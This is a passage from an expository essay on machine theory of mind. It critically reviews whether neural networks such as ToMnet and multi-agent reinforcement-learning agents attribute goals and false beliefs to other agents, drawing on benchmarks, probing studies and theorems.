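| Key and barrier: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Key and barrier: barrier sometimes in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The second row is a good example of behavior prediction without goal attribution. All three networks predicted efficient routes very well, and the rule "go to the nearer object by the shortest route" is enough for that.

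The last three rows test constancy in another way. During familiarization, the shape fetches a key, uses it to remove a barrier around an object, and then goes to the object. If the object is the goal, the shape should fetch the key only when a barrier blocks the object, and otherwise go straight there. The networks did well when there was no barrier, where it is enough to expect shapes to head straight for the object. They did little better than chance when they had to expect a trip to the key in one video but not in another, depending on whether the barrier blocked the object.

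The Bayesian model in the last column comes from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It has a variable for the target's preferences $\theta$, which gives the probability that the target will choose each object as its goal $g$. Given a goal, the target acts according to

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

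Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the negative of the cost of reaching the goal from state $s$ if the target starts with action $a$, and $\beta$ measures the target's efficiency. At $\beta=0$ the target moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it takes the best route more reliably.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with a uniform prior over preferences between a blue and a red object. After eight clear trips to blue, it assigns a probability of (8+1)/(8+2) = 0.9 to blue being the next goal. If the shape then heads for blue, that probability rises from 0.9 to nearly 1, a change of 0.1. If it heads for red, the probability that red is the goal rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a change of 0.9. The model uses the size of this change as one of its measures of surprise. Swapping the objects' positions doesn't affect these values, because $\theta$ is defined over objects rather than places.

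The near-perfect score shows that a goal code solves the task, but not that a network would learn one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the goals into the model and allowed only objects as goals, so it could not represent a preference for a place and could not have made the action network's mistake. In the reported results, the model also received the positions of everything directly, while the networks worked from video.

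Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the videos to eleven-month-olds over Zoom. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object after the swap, in a first experiment with 24 infants on this task and in a second with 48. The p-values were 0.040 and 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than one might expect for such a famous effect. Infants showed no significant difference on the key-and-barrier task, perhaps because the key was unfamiliar and they had never used one like it. A network that fails that task is therefore not necessarily doing worse than infants.

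Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, while a dummy that never showed surprise was closer, at 0.143. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (2022), Hein and Diepold reported that a video transformer matched the infants more closely than the recurrent networks did, although their analysis of the transformer's errors still found a weakness.

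### Reading a partner's destination from activations

The benchmark measures surprise, so it gives only indirect evidence about what is inside a network. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, examined the activations directly. They trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a plane. The agents shared a reward that rose as each landmark had an agent closer to it and fell with each collision, so they had to divide up the landmarks without communicating. Each agent received 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units each.

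After training the agents for 100,000 episodes, Matiisen and colleagues recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they trained a linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. They trained each probe on three quarters of the episodes and tested it on the rest. With three landmarks, chance accuracy is 33 percent.

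The probe was right 50 to 70 percent of the time when applied to the first hidden layer. It was less accurate on the second hidden layer and on the 14 input numbers, and no better than chance on the network's output. Accuracy was already above chance at the first step and rose during the episode. Matiisen and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to model each other's intentions, because the network had made the information easier to read than it was in the input.

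The result is real, but the conclusion is too strong. These networks have no memory, and their input doesn't include the other agents' velocities, so their activations at any step depend only on where everything is at that moment and the observer's own velocity. Suppose a partner is midway between two landmarks, heading for the left one in one episode and the right one in another. If the layout and the observer's velocity are the same in both episodes, the activations are also the same, so a probe would read the same thing from both. The networks can't satisfy contrast in such a case, however long they are trained.

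The probe's accuracy at the first step supports the same conclusion. No agent has moved yet, so the network can't have inferred anything from the partner's behavior in that episode. The probe reads a forecast of which agent will end up at which landmark, and a good forecast could come from geometry alone, since agents tend to go to nearby landmarks. The rise in accuracy over the episode is also expected, because a partner's position predicts its destination better as the partner gets closer to it.

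The 33 percent baseline is also too low. When the three agents end up at different landmarks, an observer that knows only its own destination can rule out one landmark and guess another agent's destination correctly half the time. Matiisen and colleagues found that the first layer carries information about the agent's own destination, usually more than about any other agent's. This may explain some of the gap between 33 and 50 percent. Results near 70 percent require more information, which geometry could provide.

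In a second experiment, Matiisen and colleagues paired one trained agent with two scripted "Sheldon" agents, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark. The trained agent only had to go to the remaining landmark. Agents trained with the standard method had developed favorite landmarks, and in the run shown in detail, the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the free landmark was a favorite. The three agents succeeded in 65, 75 and 78 percent of episodes when their favorite was free, and in 3, 2 and 2 percent when their least favorite was. Three trained agents together covered all the landmarks 48 percent of the time.

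The figures of 50 to 70 percent come from different networks than those in the other experiment, so the two results together don't show that the agents represented their partners' goals but couldn't use them. For the networks behind those figures, Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner's habits. These agents did about as well with the fixed scripts as with each other.

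The probe used the shuffled networks because the standard ones made prediction too easy. One of the standard agents ended up at the same landmark in 99 percent of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination in those episodes almost perfectly by always naming that landmark, without using the activations.

### What a probe can show

A constant answer is an extreme case of a general problem. A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what it has learned and not how the network represents things. In 2019 the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to deal with this in language networks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from the network's activations. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word goes with which label. Hewitt and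 Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In one study, probes with a hidden layer could learn random labels well. Linear probes were much worse at this but almost as good at the real task of identifying parts of speech. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence about what the network represents than the success of a probe with a hidden layer.

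For the landmark game, a researcher could sort the layouts into a few hundred types, give each type a random landmark as its label, and train the same probe on those labels. Matiisen et al. used a linear probe and tested it on new episodes, so it would probably be selective. But selectivity wouldn't show whether the network's training affected the result.

The comparison with the raw input doesn't settle that either. A network's activations can't contain more information about a partner than its input does, so any advantage of the hidden layer lies in how easy the information is to read. For example, finding the landmark nearest to a partner requires distances, which a linear probe can't compute from coordinates. If 14 numbers pass through 128 nonlinear units, some of those units will vary roughly with distance, even if their weights are random. Training the same probe on an untrained network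 would control for this. Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the input, the output and random noise, but they don't report that control, so the advantage of the first hidden layer may have little to do with learning about partners.

To test whether a probe reads the same goal across different movements, a researcher could train it on episodes where target agents reach their goals by moving left and test it on episodes where they move right. To test whether the probe can tell goals apart when the scene and movement are the same, the researcher could match the layout and the latest action exactly and vary only what the target agent did earlier. The second test requires a network with memory. If the probe reads the right goal in both tests, the activations distinguish the goal from the movement and from the scene. The researcher would still need to intervene on the activations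 to show that the network uses what the probe reads.

### Inferring a goal by running one's own policy

Designers can also give the observer a goal variable from the start. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called Self Other-Modeling. An agent's network takes in the state of the game $s$, the agent's own goal $z_{\text{self}}$ and its guess at the other player's goal $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$, and gives a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then looks for the goal that makes the other player's observed action most likely:

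$$\tilde z_{\text{other}}\;\leftarrow\;\arg\max_{z}\;\log \pi(a_{\text{other}}\mid s_{\text{other}},\, z,\, z_{\text{self}}).$$

The agent's initial guess puts equal weight on every possible goal. After each move, the agent adjusts this guess in ten small steps in the direction that improves the fit, while the network's weights stay fixed.

One of their games clearly shows the difference between predicting actions and inferring goals. Two players collect coins of three colors on a grid, and each player has a secret color. Both get the same reward at the end, which is the square of the number of coins collected in the first player's color, plus the square of the number in the second player's color, minus the square of the number in the third color. A player that has worked out its partner's color should collect coins of that color too and avoid the third.

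Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected more coins in the partner's color than in the third color. Raileanu and colleagues compared them with two kinds of agent that learned to predict the partner's next action. These agents predicted about half of the actions correctly, versus 20 percent for random guessing among the five possible actions. But they collected the third color as often as the partner's, so they didn't use what they could have inferred from their predictions about the partner's goal. Whether their activations contained the partner's color is unknown, since nobody reports having probed them.

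Across this game and two others, agents with Self Other-Modeling found the right goal in about 60 to 80 percent of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as right only if it stayed correct until the end of the episode. The method helped much less in a game where one player has to hold a door open for the other, partly because the agent needed more steps to work out the goal.

The method resembles the empathy account that Premack and Woodruff considered for Sarah, in which she put herself in the actor's place. Like that account, it assumes that others would act as the observer would with the same goal, so a partner with unusual habits could mislead the agent. Players could also see the whole grid, so the agent never had to infer what its partner believed about the grid.

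This agent has a good claim to attributing goals under the criterion. The variable $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ is separate from the action, one value can produce different moves in different layouts, and the agent acts on it. The variable also has a meaning that doesn't depend on its name, because the agent's own goal enters the same network in the same format, and training has tied that format to what earns a reward.

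The success of Self Other-Modeling is weaker evidence on whether learning produces goal representations, because the designers supplied the goal variable, the list of possible goals and the procedure for choosing among them. The agent only had to learn how someone with each goal would play. Finding a goal representation in a network without such a variable would be evidence that the task itself favors one. For the same reason, Self Other-Modeling can't support or undermine the claim that a system lacks goal representations if its designers gave it no place for other agents' goals.

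A built-in variable without such a tie to reward may not represent a goal. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) describes a system with separate modules for a person's beliefs, intent and actions. It points out that if all three are neural networks trained together to predict actions, nothing forces the intent module to output an intent. The module could output any intermediate result that helps the prediction. The action network in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark is an example, since its summary of the target's character turned out to encode a location.

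To solve this, they wrote the belief and action modules by hand and trained only the intent module, using recordings of people on a search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft. The action module is a standard route-finding algorithm that needs a destination, so the intent has to be a destination. This works, but the resulting code represents places, such as a door or a victim's position. Someone who walks through two doors to reach a victim has one goal in the ordinary sense but three successive intents in this system, so the code fails constancy on that longer time scale.

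### One policy, several goals

In every experiment so far, the researchers knew the right answer because they chose the coin color or controlled which object the shape preferred. The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) object that behavior alone is never enough to determine that answer. They were writing about machines that infer human preferences, but the problem applies to any observer of any target.

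Call a planner any procedure that turns a reward into a policy. A perfect planner $p_{+}$ finds the policy that collects the most reward. A perfectly bad planner $p_{-}$ finds the one that collects the least. An indifferent planner $p_{0}$ ignores the reward and always produces the same policy $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the best policy for a reward $R$, then

$$p_{+}(R)=\pi,\qquad p_{-}(-R)=\pi,\qquad p_{0}(0)=\pi.$$

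The middle equation holds because minimizing $-R$ is the same as maximizing $R$. A target that always collects blue coins may want them and be good at getting them, may want to avoid them and do the exact opposite of what would help, or may want nothing and simply have a habit. All three descriptions predict the same action in every possible situation, so observing more of the target's behavior could not distinguish between them.

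Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Adding two minus signs to a short program for $p_{+}$ and $R$ gives the perverse version, and treating the whole program as a fixed habit gives the indifferent version. Neither change makes the description much longer.

Woodward's experiment contains a milder ambiguity that more observation can resolve. As Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out, someone who picks the ball over the bear may want the ball or may want to avoid the bear, and researchers have usually assumed that infants think the person wants the ball. Replacing the bear with a third toy would help distinguish the two, because someone who wants the ball will still take it, but someone who was only avoiding the bear has no particular reason to. No such experiment can distinguish the perverse planner from the perfect planner, because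 they always make the same choices.

An observer can't infer goals from behavior without assuming something about how targets plan. In the Bayesian model, these assumptions are explicit. Its prior allows only positive values of $\beta$, which rules out a target that systematically picks the worst route. It also sets the cost of an ordinary step to 1, which matters because only the product of $\beta$ and $Q_g$ affects the policy. Doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ would leave the target's behavior unchanged. Self Other-Modeling assumes that the other player plans as the agent does. A network that learns to attribute goals without a built-in variable for them must also have some such assumption, either from its design or from the targets in its training data.

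The observer may still represent goals, because the ambiguity limits what can be inferred from a target's behavior, while the criterion concerns what the observer computes. If researchers assigned the goals in an experiment, they can check the observer's encoding of each goal against the assigned one, even though the observer had to rely on an assumption to infer it.

The ambiguity does limit what researchers can say about a goal code they have found. Suppose a network has a variable that satisfies constancy and contrast and takes the value "blue" for the target that collects blue coins. Researchers could call it the color the target wants and describe the rest of the network as a model of a good planner, or call it the color the target wants to avoid and describe the rest as a model of a planner that acts against its own goals. The activations and predictions are the same under both descriptions.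 Self Other-Modeling provides a reason to prefer the first, because the same network also handles the agent's own goals, which are tied to what earns the agent a reward. A network that only observes other agents lacks this link to reward.

The indifferent planner is a more serious alternative because it corresponds to the behavior-only observer. With a single target, a goal and a habit may be indistinguishable. With many targets that pursue different colors across thousands of layouts, a network could store a separate habit for each target, or it could use one procedure for getting to coins and a variable for the color. That variable would satisfy constancy and contrast even if it only selected a habit, whereas a store of unrelated habits need not contain one. Researchers can find out which of the two a network has learned.

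## Whether predictions carry over to unseen agents

Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by testing the observer on a held-out agent, a target that was absent from its training. A network that stores a separate habit for each target has none for the new one, whereas a network with one procedure for getting to coins and a variable for their color only has to infer the color for the new target.

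How much a test shows depends on what is new in it. Suppose an observer has trained on a hundred targets that each collect coins of one color. Target 101, which collects blue coins as many of the others do, is a new individual of a known kind. A target that changes color after every coin is a new kind of agent. Target 17 on a grid with unfamiliar walls is a known agent in a new situation. A test can also present a new combination of goal and belief. For example, training may have included targets with the goal of collecting blue coins and targets with false beliefs about where the red coins were, but no target that had the goal of collecting blue coins and a false belief about where they were.

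In all these cases, an observer who understands an agent's goals can still make predictions where memorized habits no longer help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the same reason for describing AI systems in terms of goals and beliefs. If a system acts as if it has a certain goal, one can make reasonable predictions about its behavior in situations where nobody has observed it. A fair test includes a few examples of a new agent's past behavior, because the observer can't know its particular preferences in advance.

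### The three parts of ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built ToMnet for this kind of test. In each round of training, the network receives some past episodes of one target, without a name or any information about its rewards. It then has to predict what the same target will do on a new grid. Because the target keeps changing, the network has to learn how to size up a target quickly, which machine-learning researchers call meta-learning. ToMnet has three parts:

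1. The character net reads each past episode $\tau_j$ separately, turns it into a short list of numbers, and adds up the lists: $e_{\text{char}}=\sum_j f(\tau_j)$.
2. The mental-state net reads what the target has done so far in the current episode, together with the character summary: $e_{\text{mental}}=g(\tau_{0:t-1},\,e_{\text{char}})$.
3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the grid. It gives a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the target will end up taking each object, and a map of where the target will spend its time.

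Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together to make the predictions accurate. The shared weights work like a Bayesian prior about targets in general, and the summaries work like an update on the particular target. As with jointly trained intent modules, the parts are named for what their designers hoped they would compute, which may not be what they actually compute.

### Targets without goals

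In the first experiment, the targets had no goals. Each one chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, regardless of its position. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ determines how lopsided they tend to be. At $\alpha=0.01$, a typical target takes the same action nearly every time, while at $\alpha=3$ most targets mix their actions. ToMnet trained on 1,000 targets with the same $\alpha$ and received between zero and ten past actions of each. This experiment left out the mental-state net.

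The best possible prediction here is a matter of counting. If the observer has seen $n$ actions, the probability that the next one will be $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{\alpha+\text{count}(a)}{5\alpha+n}.$$

Before any observation, this formula gives every action a probability of 0.2. After one step to the left, it gives "left" a probability of 1.01/1.05 = 0.96 for $\alpha=0.01$, but only 4/16 = 0.25 for $\alpha=3$. ToMnet's predictions for unseen targets were close to the formula's. When the character summary had only two numbers, it sorted the targets by which actions they had taken most often.

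Rabinowitz and colleagues consider this result unsurprising, since earlier work had shown that neural networks can learn such inferences. But ToMnet predicted unseen individuals almost as well as possible even though they had no goals for it to represent, so transfer to new individuals is not sufficient for goal attribution.

Predictions can carry over to unseen individuals even when those individuals have no minds. In *Theory of Machine Networks*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) trained a simplified version of ToMnet to predict the movement of cars in a racing simulator from changes in throttle, braking and steering. After training on 42 cars, the network had a mean squared error of 0.004 on those cars and 0.008 on 12 new ones. They considered this very strong generalization, because the movements ranged from about 0.1 to 60. However, they didn't compare the network with a simple baseline,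 such as assuming that each car keeps moving as it just did, so the task may have been easy.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested each ToMnet on a new kind of random target, drawn with a different $\alpha$ from its training targets, and its predictions got worse. The counting formula shows why. An observer trained on $\alpha=0.01$ that sees a target step left once gives "left" a probability of 0.96 for the next step, but a target from the $\alpha=3$ group repeats its first action with a probability of only 0.25. An observer trained on $\alpha=3$ underestimates how often a target from the $\alpha=0.01$ group repeats its first action.

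When ToMnet trained on both groups, it learned to infer which group a target came from. Suppose the groups are equally common. After a target steps left once, the best estimate of the probability that its next step is also left is the average of 0.96 and 0.25, about 0.61. If it steps left again, it probably belongs to the repetitive group, and the estimate rises to 0.84. If it steps up, the probability that it belongs to that group falls to about 5 percent, and the estimate for "left" drops to 0.25. So whether a target counts as a new kind depends on the range of the training data, and an observer can predict more kinds of agents without representing their goals.

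### Targets that seek rewards

Counting past actions no longer works once targets have goals and the layout changes. Suppose a target has stepped left three times to reach a pink object, and on a new grid the pink object is on its right. The formula for $\alpha=0.01$ would give "left" a probability of 0.99. To predict the target's next step correctly, the observer has to carry over which object the target was heading for.

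Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this with target agents that planned perfectly. Each grid had walls, four objects and a starting position, all placed at random. Each target had its own rewards for the objects, usually with one much higher than the rest. Moving carried a small penalty, and taking any object ended the episode. ToMnet's predictions improved as it was given more of a target's past actions. When its character summary had only two numbers, targets with the same highest-reward object had similar summaries, even if ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action.

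In one example, ToMnet was shown a target that preferred the pink object, then had to predict what the target would do in a closed-off chamber where it could reach only the blue one. ToMnet predicted that it would take the blue object, which would end the episode and avoid further penalties for moving. A simple rule that the target approaches pink objects would not produce this prediction. In another experiment, a fifth of the targets received a much larger penalty for each move and so usually took the nearest object. If ToMnet was shown a target making a long detour to an orange object, it predicted that the target would go for orange from anywhere on a new grid. If the target had instead taken the shortest path to a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again. These predictions reflected a trade-off between the target's preference for an object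 and the penalty for reaching it.

This is much better evidence of a goal code than the experiment with random targets. But the new layouts came from the same random generator as the training layouts. ToMnet trained on 32 million examples (2 million batches of 16), so it had probably seen many trapped targets before. The architecture doesn't guarantee a goal code either. A network that Gandhi and colleagues adapted from ToMnet for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark associated targets with places. Remembering places would not have helped ToMnet itself, because the objects changed position from grid to grid.

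### Held-out neural networks

Rabinowitz and colleagues then used three kinds of trained neural networks as targets. Blind targets could not see the grid but could remember their own past actions and rewards. Memoryless targets saw a five-by-five window of squares and reacted only to that. The third kind had both the window and a memory. All of them earned the most by visiting a certain spot first and then taking their favorite object. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these targets and tested it on another 120.

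The 120 held-out targets came from only 30 separately trained networks, ten of each kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues turned each network into four targets by relabeling the objects in its input, so that a target that preferred blue became one that preferred pink. The test networks were of the same kinds as the training networks and differed from them only in the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training.

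The table gives the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability ToMnet assigned to the action the target took. Lower is better, and giving each of the five actions a probability of 0.2 would score 1.61.

| Version of ToMnet | Known targets, new episodes | Held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither summary | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Character net only | 0.84 | 0.86 |
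| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Both, with character summaries shuffled among targets | 1.57 | 1.69 |

With both nets, ToMnet predicted unseen agents almost as well as the agents it had trained on. A score of 0.73 means that it typically gave the correct action a probability of about 0.48. Shuffling the character summaries made its predictions for unseen agents slightly worse than giving every action equal probability, so it relied heavily on what it had inferred about each agent. The version with only the mental-state net did worse on unseen agents than on training agents. It saw only the current episode and may have learned to recognize particular training agents by their quirks.

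When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information the character summary could carry, its contents became easier to interpret. Two of its eight numbers encoded which of the three kinds a target belonged to, two encoded the favorite object, and four went unused. The summary also split the memoryless targets into two groups that its designers had not known about, one that explored the grid by following walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left. Wall-following is a habit, and ToMnet stored it alongside the favorite object because both helped it predict unseen agents. Accurate predictions of held-out targets therefore can't show whether an observer has represented a habit or a preference.

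Rabinowitz and colleagues don't report training ToMnet on two of these kinds and testing it on the third, so the random targets are the only evidence about new kinds. For a new combination of goal and belief, the closest test is a version of their false-belief experiment in which objects never changed places in ToMnet's training data.

### Rare situations

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that only theory of mind has the potential to cope with rare situations, where observations are scarce, because people's observable behavior shows only part of their rich mental lives. A system that only extrapolates people's paths would lack this potential and could not explain why they act as they do.

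The argument is convincing when the rare situation is made of familiar parts. Suppose an office worker has left by the same stairs five hundred times, and today she learns that they are on fire. A model based on her history predicts that she will take the stairs. An observer that represents her as wanting to get out and believing the stairs are blocked predicts that she will use another exit. It can do this without having seen a fire, because it has already learned how people get around obstacles. But if people plan differently when they panic, this observer will also be wrong, for the same reason that ToMnet was wrong about a new kind of target.

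Cuzzolin calls it an open question how theory of mind can make up for missing observations if it is itself built from observations. One possible answer is that the observer starts with some theory, either innate or supplied by its designers. Cuzzolin also proposes that an observer with no evidence about another agent should start from its own way of thinking, much as Self Other-Modeling does. This would help with a new kind of agent only if it resembles the observer. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on what its past behavior can reveal about its behavior in new environments, so even an observer that is right to attribute beliefs can't always predict what the agent will do.

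Models of things without minds can also predict behavior in rare situations. Someone who understands friction can predict how a car will behave on ice without having seen a car on ice. Correctly predicting behavior in a rare situation is evidence that the observer has a model whose parts it can recombine, but further tests are needed to show whether those parts are goals and beliefs.

Cuzzolin's formal definition doesn't settle this. It describes machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping $f$ that takes an agent $a$ in an environment $e$ to a model $m$. The model in turn takes an environment to a set of "insights" $o$ about the agent:

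$$f(a,e)=m,\qquad m(e)=o.$$

The insights may include the agent's intention, its emotional state or its most likely future decision. Since predicting a future decision is enough, an observer can meet the definition by behavior prediction alone, as the counting formula for random targets does. Cuzzolin's accompanying principles add stricter requirements, such as several kinds of insight and an observer that actively seeks evidence to resolve ambiguities.

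### What a general agent must know about others

A more theoretical question is whether an agent could do without a model of others at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Other agents are part of an environment, so the theorem might seem to guarantee models of them too.

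The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ must stay the same over time. The agent receives goals that may consist of up to $n$ steps, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

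$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof derives this estimate from the agent's choices when a goal can be met in either of two ways. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pushing a door opens it. The agent can succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times in 20 pushes or if it opens more than $k$ times, but it must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A capable agent picks the more likely one. The researcher repeats this with different values of $k$ and notes where the choice changes. If the door opens 35 percent of the time, the choice changes near $k=7$, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35.

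The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error bound is 0.07 for a probability of 0.35 and 0.015 for a probability of 0.01, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent covered by the theorem may never have learned about some of the unlikely transitions. So the theorem gives little reason to think that general agents must predict others well in rare situations. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities.

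To see what the theorem implies about other agents, suppose the environment contains a target that chooses action $b$ according to a policy $\pi$. Then

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

where $T$ is the probability of the next state once both have acted. The theorem guarantees a good estimate of the left-hand side. At best, this reveals $\pi$, which is how the target behaves. A target that wants blue coins and a target with a mere habit of collecting them can have the same $\pi$, and the guaranteed model is then the same for both. So the theorem delivers behavior prediction, not goal attribution. Richens and colleagues themselves say that it proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

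The theorem supports even fewer conclusions about beliefs. In the two-box test, the target acts on what it saw earlier, and the current positions of the food and the target don't include that information. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the agent to see everything that affects what happens next. Adding the target's memory to the visible state would meet that requirement, but the agent could then look up what the target believes.

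Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the world. The extension depends on goals that refer to the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent need not know the hidden world. An observer that competes for food can usually see whether it got the food, so the result doesn't show that it must represent its rival's beliefs. The result could apply to an agent that has to achieve goals such as "the rival ends up believing that the left box is empty". Such an agent would have to encode how its actions affect beliefs, although Cifuentes notes that it might achieve a goal without realizing it.

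None of this guarantees transfer to unseen agents, because the theorem concerns many goals in one fixed environment, and a new partner changes the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that faces several environments without being told which one it is in. The paper proves that if two environments call for incompatible actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them.

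Yamin and colleagues don't discuss partners, but one can treat a partner's secret goal as the hidden difference between environments. In Raileanu and colleagues' coin game, a partner's color determines which coins the other player should collect, so a player that does nearly as well as possible with both blue and red partners must remember something that distinguishes them. This gives a version of contrast, since the same scene leads to different memories when the partners' goals differ. It doesn't guarantee constancy, because the player could remember two blue partners in completely different ways. The player also doesn't need to distinguish partners that call for the same response, such as one that wants blue coins and one that collects them out of habit.

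### When transfer fails

An observer that predicts its training agents well but new agents badly may have overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training agents that don't apply to others. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) makes this comparison with one test set of familiar agents and another of new ones. According to the paper, a model that has overfitted to particular agents' paths should do much worse on the new agents, while one whose representation of mental states is not tied to particular agents should remain stable.

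However, overfitting doesn't rule out a goal representation. The version of ToMnet with only the mental-state net worsened from 0.83 on familiar targets to 0.98 on unseen ones, but it still did better than the version without either summary, which scored 1.12. Only part of what it had learned was specific to particular targets, and the rest carried over. An observer might even represent each training partner's goals correctly and lack only a way to infer those of an unseen agent.

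The failure may also come from the observer's design. According to *MetaMind* (2026), most earlier methods for giving agents a theory of mind require the number of agents and their roles to be specified in advance, so they can't handle new partners or groups of a different size without further training. A network with input slots for two partners will fail with three, regardless of what it represents about the two. The observer's own actions can also cause the failure, as they may have for the landmark-game agents that had favorite landmarks.

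If an observer's predictions fail for unseen agents, a researcher can narrow down the cause by retesting it on the training agents with the objects moved. If it predicts that a familiar agent will go to the object's old place, it probably never encoded that agent's goal. If it predicts that the agent will go to the new place, the researcher can freeze the part that turns a goal into predicted actions and retrain only the part that reads past behavior, using a few dozen new agents. If predictions for further unseen agents then become accurate, the frozen part already contained a general procedure for predicting how an agent with a given goal would act. If they don't, the researcher still has to check that the new agents plan as the training agents did, because an observer that encodes goals correctly but makes the wrong assumptions about planning would fail in the same way.

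## Whether the observer allows for false beliefs

An observer may know a target well and have its goal right, but still predict its behavior badly because the target is mistaken about the world. False belief became the best-known criterion for theory of mind because, when the target is mistaken, as in the two-box test, an observer that attributes beliefs makes a different prediction from one that relies on its own knowledge.

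Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most don't require the participant to represent another's mental state, and some don't require representing any mental state. Their criticism implies that passing a sound test must require both representing a mental state and distinguishing the target's state from one's own.

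The false-belief test clearly meets the condition that the observer must tell the target's belief apart from its own, since an observer that confuses the two gives the wrong answer. Whether passing requires representing a mental state is much less clear, because an observer can also pass by using the rule about where the target last had a clear line of sight to the food.

### Objects that swap places out of sight

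Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a false-belief test for ToMnet. The targets were the networks with both a memory and a five-by-five window, which let them see two squares in every direction. As before, a target earned the most by stepping on a certain square, the subgoal, and then taking its favorite of four objects. When it stepped on the subgoal, the four objects instantly traded places with probability 0.1. If the swap happened entirely outside its window, the target's next action was the same as if nothing had moved, and it could head for a place its favorite object had left.

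ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swaps. The researchers trained it on 40 of these targets and tested it on another 40, giving it four past episodes of each target.

In a scenario that the researchers built by hand, a target passes its favorite object, a blue one, on the way to the subgoal and then has to go back to the left for it. By making the path longer, they could put the blue object outside the window at the moment of the swap. They measured how much the swap reduced the probability $\pi$ of turning back:

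$$\Delta\pi_{\text{left}}=\frac{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})-\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})}\times 100\%.$$

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, for example, the reduction is 87.5 percent. For the real targets, the probability fell steeply when the swap was at most two squares away and stayed the same when it was farther away. ToMnet predicted this pattern.

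The researchers then checked ordinary mazes, comparing each target's behavior with and without a swap. Here too, ToMnet predicted that nearby swaps would affect the next action much more than distant ones. But the boundary between the two was blurred, and ToMnet predicted some effect even from swaps the target could not have seen. It also correctly predicted that an unseen swap would change the target's path later.

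The most surprising result came from a ToMnet trained on mazes without swaps. Its predictions in the ordinary mazes followed qualitatively the same curves, although it had never seen a target act on a false belief about where an object was.

### A grasp of belief or a rule about distance

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own lasting picture of the world, even when that picture is wrong. They attributed this to its exposure to competent agents with limited sight rather than to anything special in its design.

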